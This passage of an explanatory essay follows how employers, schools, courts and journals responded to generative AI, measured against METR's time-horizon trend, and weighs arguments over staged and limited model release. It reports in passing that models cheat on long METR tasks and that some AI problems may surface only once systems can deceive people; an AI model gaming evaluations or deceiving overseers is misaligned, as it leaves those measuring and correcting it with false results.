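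Many workers also used AI tools their employers did not control. When asked how they got AI tools for work, 70% of employees named free public tools and 42% named tools their employer provided. In late 2025, more Americans told Gallup they used AI than said their employer had adopted it, and Gallup inferred that some were using personal tools, HR Dive reported.

### Fast rules and slow compliance

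An employer can change a rule with one email, without public comment or legislative review. It can also try a rule on a few thousand people first and withdraw it if it fails. JPMorgan banned ChatGPT less than three months after its release, and Samsung did so about a month after the first reports of leaks. American federal judges, by contrast, generally need three years to amend a rule.

But employers can still take time to adapt after an announcement. JPMorgan took about 20 months from ChatGPT's release to give a whole group of staff a secure alternative, and Samsung's consumer division took more than 42 months to allow outside tools. Both companies had far more money and technical skill than most employers. A small company without those resources may never do more than tell staff to be careful.

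Bans are also hard to enforce because workers, like students, can use AI on their own phones. They have good reason to, since it saves them effort and nobody may notice. In the Melbourne study, almost half of participants worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and 56% had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

Among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% said they had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues took this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective.

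The study shows that many people break bans, but not that bans make leaks more common, because its figures cover only people who use AI. Suppose a company has no AI policy, 600 of its 1,000 workers use AI, and 33% of those users, or 198 people, upload something sensitive. If a ban cut the number of users to 200 and 67% of them uploaded something sensitive, that would be 134 people. The ban would have prevented a third of the leaks even though the rate among users had doubled. Companies whose staff handle more sensitive material are also more likely to impose bans, which could explain some of the higher rate.

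Training has similarly mixed results. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to evaluate AI's output critically most of the time (53% against 40%). They were also more likely to use AI inappropriately or carelessly (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often each group used it. Trained staff may trust the tools more, or believe they know when they can safely ignore a rule.

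A clear policy may even increase use. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a Gallup survey of employees whose employers provided AI tools. Of those who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies, 68% used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 47% of the rest. Companies keen on AI may also write clearer policies, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, some workers probably hold back until they know what their employer allows, so a vague rule may restrain cautious staff while others keep using AI.

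### Applicants who use AI

Employers have much less control over applicants' use of AI than over their staff's. A cover letter used to show something about how a person writes and how much they want the job, but a chatbot can now produce a good one for anybody. Suppose that 80% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones could once write a good letter, which made strong applicants about 2.7 times as likely to write one. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, a good letter is almost no evidence that an applicant is strong.

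About 80% of hiring managers disliked AI-generated CVs and cover letters, and 74% said they could spot AI in an application, according to 2024 data from CV Genius cited by Fortune (2025). Their ability to spot it is doubtful, since markers at the University of Reading noticed very few AI-written exam answers, though nobody had told them to look for any.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, at first banned job applicants from using AI. In February 2025 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported that applicants for marketing as well as engineering jobs had to agree not to use AI assistants while applying. The company encouraged its employees to use the same tools at work. In May it still asked candidates to write 200 to 400 words without AI on why they wanted to work there, so that it could judge their unaided communication,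 according to Fortune (2025).

Two months later the company replaced the ban with a rule for each stage of hiring, published in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025). Applicants must write the first draft of a CV or an answer themselves, and may then have Claude refine it. They may also use Claude to research the company and practise for interviews. They may not use AI in take-home tests unless Anthropic allows it for a particular task, such as a coding challenge, or in live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise.

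The new rule makes more sense for a company that wants people who work well with AI, but Anthropic has to trust applicants to follow much of it. It cannot see whether an applicant wrote the first draft or whether a take-home answer came from Claude. A live interview is harder to fake, but over video an applicant can still read answers from a second screen, as the University of Sydney's demonstration of an online oral exam suggested.

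An employer that wants to be sure applicants aren't using AI can interview them in person, as the accountancy body ACCA did with its exams when it went back to exam centres. Travel and staff time make this practical only for a shortlist, so AI-written applications still influence who gets on it. A supervised test that permits AI measures a skill the job may require, but it shows less about what applicants can do without AI.

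Anthropic also uses Claude in hiring, to write job descriptions, develop interview questions and transcribe interviews, but says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions. It plans to review its rules for applicants regularly as AI capabilities change. It replaced its strict rule within about five months of the first news reports about that rule.

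## How far AI capability moved while institutions responded

Anthropic took about five months in 2025 to replace its rule for job applicants, which is quick for an employer. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimates that around the same time Anthropic's best public model went from completing software tasks that take a skilled person an hour to tasks that take an hour and forty minutes. Most schools, courts and publishers took years to respond, and AI improved far more in that time.

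### What models could do in 2022 and in 2026

AI became good at essays early. GPT-4, released in March 2023, earned better marks than real students in the University of Reading's experiment, and by August 2026 the MIT committee thought AI could credibly answer almost any written undergraduate assignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Teachers who had responded to ChatGPT by setting harder questions would have had to reconsider that approach.

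Progress in legal research is harder to trace because the early and later tests measured different things. GPT-4 made up far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 in the early test, but that test covered scholarly references, not court cases. The later test, of legal research products, counted faulty answers rather than invented citations.

Fake images, voices and videos became convincing at different times. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Two months later, an AI-made picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled many people online. OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 with silent clips, and released a version with speech and other sound in September 2025. The federal evidence committee had started work on AI evidence almost two years before that release.

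AI has advanced most in acting as an agent that carries out tasks, because ChatGPT could only write text in 2022. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, book appointments and test websites. In OpenAI's simulations, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

An agent that fails more than a quarter of its tasks can be too unreliable for bookkeeping but good enough for a student who wants to cheat, because the student needs only a pass. If it completed 72.6% of a course's 30 online assignments and got nothing for the rest, it would finish about 22, enough to pass most courses. Coursework may be easier or harder than OSWorld, so the actual rate could differ.

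### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress over these years is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs, so the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. The model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

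log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the number of minutes a task takes a human, p is the model's chance of completing it, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α/β = 6 has a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes, and each increase of 1 in α/β doubles it.

At its time horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

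When ChatGPT came out, the best models could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to AI Directory. METR puts GPT-4 at three and a half minutes, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) at two hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at just over five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working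 week.

Growth has also sped up. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. Faisal reports about 3.6 months from the November update.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. For Claude Opus 4.6, the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the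 31 longest tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the others. Models also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a finding that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

### Coursework and office work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Most office work is messier, and models do worse at it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal puts the results at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and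 none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In its update, METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar" on this task, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it.

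These results suggest that employers have more time than METR's chart implies, but the results are less reassuring for schools. A homework assignment is much more like one of METR's tasks than like a day at the office. It comes with written instructions, requires little knowledge of earlier conversations and often has an answer the teacher can check. Teachers write it that way to be fair to students, but this also makes it easier for a model to do.

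METR's main figure is for tasks that models complete 50% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that models reach 80% success on the same tasks two doublings later, which was 14 months at the old pace and would be about seven at 3.6 months per doubling.

### The delays, counted in doublings

The table gives the date each institution began enforcing a response that dealt with at least part of its problem. The number of doublings is based on METR's post-2023 estimate of one every 4.3 months. The count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, except for the evidence rules, where it starts when the federal committee took up the subject, and browser agents, where it starts when Perplexity made its Comet browser free to students. The last column lists a leading model of the time and its time horizon.

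| Response | Start | In force | Months | Doublings | Leading model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in Mata v. Avianca | Nov 2022 | June 2023 | 7 | 1.6 | GPT-4, 3.5 minutes |
| JPMorgan's in-house chatbot | Nov 2022 | July 2024 | 20 | 4.7 | GPT-4o, about 6 minutes |
| University of Sydney's secure assessments | Nov 2022 | Aug 2025 | 32 | 7.4 | GPT-5, 3.6 hours |
| ACCA's return to exam centres | Nov 2022 | Mar 2026 | 39 | 9.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours |
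| ICML's rejections over AI use in reviews | Nov 2022 | Mar 2026 | 39 | 9.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours |
| Florida's rule on legal citations | Nov 2022 | June 2026 | 42 | 9.8 | Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more |
| New York City's limits on student AI | Nov 2022 | Sept 2026 | 45 | 10.5 | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week |
| arXiv's submission quota | Nov 2022 | Oct 2026 | 46 | 10.7 | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week |
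| Federal evidence rules on deepfakes and AI output | Oct 2023 | Not yet | 38 so far | 8.8 so far | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week |
| Rules that stop agents from taking online courses | Sept 2025 | Not yet in most places | 15 so far | 3.5 so far | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week |

At one doubling every 4.3 months, the length of task that models could complete grew roughly 170-fold (7.4 doublings) in the 32 months before the University of Sydney's secure assessments took effect. For New York City, the same rate over 45 months gives 10.5 doublings, or about 1,450-fold growth.

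METR's individual measurements give a rough check on the table's figures. The increase from 30 seconds in late 2022 to GPT-5's 214 minutes is 428-fold, or 8.7 doublings. The increase from 30 seconds to a 40-hour week is 4,800-fold, or 12.2 doublings. Both are higher than the table's figures, though the 30-second starting point is approximate. If the older doubling time of 196 days had held, New York's delay would have covered only seven doublings, a 128-fold increase.

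The doublings in the first two rows also reflect less progress than the later ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. JPMorgan's chatbot arrived when models were still in that easier range, so the technology had changed less than 4.7 doublings suggests.

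Courts look fast in the first row because they already had the power to punish careless lawyers. The delay was under four months if counted from the first harm, when Mata's lawyers filed their brief on 1 March 2023. The penalty they received did not stop other lawyers from filing similar briefs, and Florida took another three years to write a clearer rule.

### Fewer errors per use, more cases

A long delay matters less when a problem comes from a weakness in the models, because the problem shrinks as models improve. Florida's rule came after almost ten doublings but was still not obsolete. Chatbots had become less likely to invent cases, and a promise that every cited authority exists is equally useful however good the model is.

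Cases still rose because people used AI more, so the growth that matters for courts and journals is in the number of unchecked AI drafts. METR's horizon doesn't measure that number, and nobody has counted the drafts.

Better models may eventually reduce the number of cases without any new rule, but the errors that remain, such as invented quotations from real decisions, are harder to catch.

### Abilities that outgrow a rule

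Deepfakes and browser agents cause more trouble as AI models get better. A response that relies on what AI cannot do may be out of date before it takes effect. For example, the weekly quizzes and discussion posts that some teachers set in place of essays stopped working once agents could complete them, though supervised exams still work.

The evidence rules face a longer gap, because the draft rule on deepfakes could not take effect under the normal process before December 2029, three years from now. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would double ten times by then, from one working week to about 20 working years. This is only an extrapolation, and it concerns software tasks, not fake voices. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. Still, judges would be applying a rule written in the mid-2020s to systems very unlike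 those that existed when it was drafted.

The draft would partly address this, because a disputed file's history would matter more than how convincing it sounds. But an agent that can operate a computer might weaken this safeguard too, by faking the surrounding files and dates that forensic examiners check. Records that a phone's owner cannot edit, such as the phone company's call log, would be harder to forge.

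### Whether slow adoption gives institutions more time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has more time than the growth in AI capability suggests. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the pair's 2025 paper, divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, some people adopt the products early, and then organisations and habits adapt. Each stage takes time, and Narayanan sees a big gap between models and useful products. The pair expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, as happened with earlier technologies.

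User numbers seem to contradict this. ChatGPT grew from a million users in its first week to more than a billion by August 2026, and within a few years most British undergraduates were using generative AI for assessed work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later guide, summarised by daily.dev, that instant access to a tool is not the same as meaningful integration.

Gallup's surveys of American workers support that reply, since only 16% of employees used AI every day in August 2026. Companies cannot reorganise around a tool that most of their staff rarely use. Models are also weaker at real office work than at METR's tasks, so employers probably have longer to adjust jobs than the curve implies.

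The argument is much less reassuring for schools and courts, because the harm there starts at an earlier stage than the response. On the day a chatbot is released, a student can have it write an essay and a lawyer can cite a case it invented, without any change to the university or the court. New exams and court rules belong to the last stage, adaptation, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. If students take one year to adopt a tool and their university takes three to respond, the university's marks are unreliable for two years. The number of users hardly matters with deepfakes, since one convincing recording can mislead a judge.

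Slow adoption could still give institutions time to adapt to browser agents, which most people do not yet use for long tasks. Price may be one reason, since one service that completes online courses cost $2,400 a year. But OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 40-fold a year. If the service passed on that saving in full, its annual price would fall to $60 after one year.

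## Whether institutions would have adapted without public release

Nobody can observe what would have happened after 2022 without ChatGPT. The nearest comparison is the period just before its release, when language models could already write plausible prose but few people outside research and software had used one.

### GPT-2 and the years of notice

OpenAI first used the argument about giving society time as a reason to hold a model back. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model that continued a given text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. It published a much smaller version instead, then larger ones in May and August and the complete model in November. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said this staged release would give people time to assess the models and discuss what they meant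 for society. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt.

During those nine months, a Cornell University team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and warned that November that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. Many universities learned that detectors were unreliable only after 2023, when they used them to accuse students. The warning had been public for more than three years, but OpenAI's partners came from AI and security research, not from the institutions that would need it.

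OpenAI could not have given institutions much more time by itself. It admitted at the outset that other researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 results, and by August it had spoken to five organisations that had done so, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. Staged releases can also fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered limited access.

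Schools had more than nine months to adapt, because developers could use the stronger GPT-3 from 2020. In November 2021, scholars writing for the University of Calgary (2021) warned that AI might soon write entire essays, and that teachers and educational leaders had "little guidance, policy or oversight". The University of Sydney took 32 months from ChatGPT's release to put secure assessments in place. If it had started when OpenAI announced GPT-2, the same process would have ended in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

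Institutions had good reason to ignore GPT-2, which by OpenAI's account wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. GPT-3 is a better test of whether they would have adapted without public release, and schools adapted little in its first two years. There is less evidence on courts. Police used face recognition for years before the federal evidence committee took up AI, but lawyers had little opportunity to file citations invented by AI before a free chatbot existed.

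Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Los Angeles schools blocked the site, and within eight weeks Science banned AI-written text. EdSurge's *Can Anti-Plagiarism Tools Detect When AI Chatbots Write Student Essays?* (21 December 2022) described a rush of articles about students using ChatGPT, and a finance student who had sold about five AI-written papers before the idea caught on. Institutions acted when their own students and authors started using the technology. A research paper or a private demonstration would probably not have prompted the same response. This is good evidence for the weak form of OpenAI's claim.

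If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, schools would not necessarily still be unprepared, because another company would probably have released a similar chatbot. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Without ChatGPT, a chatbot like it would therefore probably have reached the public a few months to two years after November 2022.

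### How release can use up the time it gives

A popular release also attracts competitors and investors. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on language models. ChatGPT brought OpenAI money and attention and helped turn it into a product company. More money and competitors speed up research, so stronger systems arrive sooner. An institution that starts preparing earlier may therefore also have to be ready earlier.

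In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they shorten the time left to prepare for more powerful AI. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, which cut the time to prepare from twenty years to eight, though Alexander thought they had probably overreacted. He wrote that if OpenAI wanted a gradual transition, it would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted, and only then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed in February, and OpenAI was about to announce GPT-4.

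OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the start of deployment planning to early August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not cause OpenAI to build GPT-4. But institutions had less than four months between the two releases, and hardly any redesigned an exam in that time.

Releasing an AI system early leaves institutions better prepared for a stronger one only if it speeds up their preparations by more than it speeds up the stronger system's arrival. If ChatGPT came out a year before a rival would have released something similar, schools began adapting a year earlier than they otherwise would have. But if the spending ChatGPT set off also brought today's agents forward by a year, schools got no extra time to prepare for those agents.

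Nobody has measured how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI, but METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete allow a rough guess at the upper limit. Task length doubled about every 6.4 months on the older trend and has doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. At the faster pace, the four years since ChatGPT's release contain about 11 doublings, which would have taken six years at the slower pace. If ChatGPT caused the whole acceleration, it brought today's models forward by two years. Better chips and training methods presumably account for much of the acceleration, but even if ChatGPT caused only half, that would cancel a one-year head start for institutions.

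Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch would affect the race among developers. They expected that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not delay further. It noted that quiet publicity has limited effect when a new capability is easy for people to use.

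OpenAI's public answer to the objection is that progress is continuous, so each system is good practice for the next. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* conceded that developers might have to slow down at critical points to give society time to adapt. Alexander, who had not asked the company, guessed that it had further reasons. In his account, a careful company that builds a lead now can use it to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Research now also uses up easy improvements that might otherwise cause a sudden jump, and may bring a frightening but minor accident early enough for governments to react.

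A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates why a later pause might be worth more. It borrows a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to outdoing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Let F be the share of that progress completed, from 0 to 1. The danger accumulated so far is then proportional to:

9^F − 1

This equals 2 halfway through the progress and 8 at the end, so three quarters of the danger comes in the second half. Because progress speeds up, AI takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point, and the remaining danger falls in the last three months. On average, each of those months is about 16 times as dangerous as an earlier one. The curve is an assumption, but if the real one is similar, a little time near the end is worth a lot of time now.

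Alexander doubted that moving quickly early on would leave more time later. OpenAI's lead did not last, because rivals had comparable language models within months. Safety researchers told him they already had enough work with existing models. The plan also requires companies to become cautious just when their products are most valuable. That last doubt matters most for schools and courts, because when OpenAI paused some training in 2026, the reasons it gave concerned its own models and security.

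### People who did not agree to take part

In 2023, Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objected in The Hill that OpenAI was experimenting on the public without consent. *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* compared this to a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for it. Drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent, and Mizrahi wanted AI companies to do the same and prove their products safe before a general release.

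The comparison fits people who chose to use AI better than people affected by someone else's use of it. Steven Schwartz chose to use ChatGPT, but his client did not choose to have his lawsuit cite cases that ChatGPT invented, and Avianca did not choose to pay lawyers to look for them. Consent is a weak defence of early release when so much of the harm falls on people who never used the product.

However, a trial modeled on drug testing, with a few hundred volunteers, would have missed much of the harm because it could not show what happens to homework once nearly every student has a chatbot. A trial in a few willing school districts might have shown this, and it would also have given researchers the comparison groups that New York City now lacks.

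### Notice without general release

A developer can also warn the people who need to prepare without giving everyone the system. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a long safety report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but did not intend to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally leaked a blog post warning of coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

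Anthropic let companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for defenders and commits up to $100 million in free use. The head start gave these organisations time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic's limited release of its model gave organisations little time to adapt. When Anthropic published its technical account, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, according to the website Mostly Serious. On 30 June, twelve weeks after the limited release, the US Department of Commerce lifted its restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By late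 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

OpenAI then similarly planned a broad release of Astra but limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had already said in its 2025 safety document that it might restrict some future models to trusted users.

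Limited release suits problems that a few organisations can fix for everyone. Apple can repair a flaw on millions of phones, but nobody can send every teacher a new exam. Exam boards, university regulators and the makers of course websites come closest to having that reach. With early access to ChatGPT, a university could have run the University of Reading's experiment before its students could use the tool. Institutions with early access would still have needed a reason to act, and the Calgary warning suggests that knowing about a problem was not enough.

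Someone also has to choose who gets early access. If the developer chooses, testers may hold back criticism for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board could choose instead, but Anthropic chose its own partners.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since warned of a danger without releasing the models that found it. In July 2026, Anthropic published weaknesses that its model had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* said these weaknesses did not affect any system in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods.

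Governments and companies can use the time this notice gives them to replace the affected cryptography, because standards without these weaknesses already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In July, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) had said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing to new ones. Courts are less prepared for deepfakes, for which they have only a draft rule held in reserve.

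Secrecy also has drawbacks. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements. The two companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly they reported them or how long a head start the government had. The companies cannot control how long that head start lasts because, as they acknowledge, other laboratories are working on the same problems.

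### Whether lessons from small harms carry over

OpenAI's argument for early release depends on AI systems making mistakes that society can survive and learn from, such as inventing citations. If a system's first serious failure killed many people, society would not have had a series of smaller mistakes to learn from.

Some learning probably carries over anyway. Anthropic argues that engineers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and that plans made in advance usually need changing. A university that has learned to supervise exams, or a court that has learned to ask where a file came from, can apply that lesson to later AI systems. Practice may also make officials quicker to believe the next warning.

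But the most dangerous problems may give no early sign. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that even if AI safety is practically unsolvable, it might look easy until very powerful systems exist, because some problems may appear only when a system is capable enough to deceive people. Mowshowitz expects that at some points existing precautions will stop working just as failures become far more dangerous. In 2025 he supported releasing models step by step, but only if developers use the experience partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

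A record of safe releases can also be falsely reassuring. If each new system had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is a very high risk, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten in a row would cause none. GPT-2 shows how people can misread such a record. It did no serious harm, and OpenAI later described its caution as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Mowshowitz replies that nobody knew this in 2019, and that OpenAI found out by releasing the model in stages, while it could still stop the release.

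Institutions that wait for harm before acting are especially poorly prepared for harm that can't be undone. The federal evidence committee can defensibly wait for more deepfake cases before acting on fake voicemails, since a court can reopen a case. Governments that waited in the same way for an attack on hospitals or a new biological weapon would start writing rules only after the first attack. The cryptography findings show that companies and governments can instead act on test results before anyone has used a weakness, but this worked partly because specialists had spent years preparing replacements.
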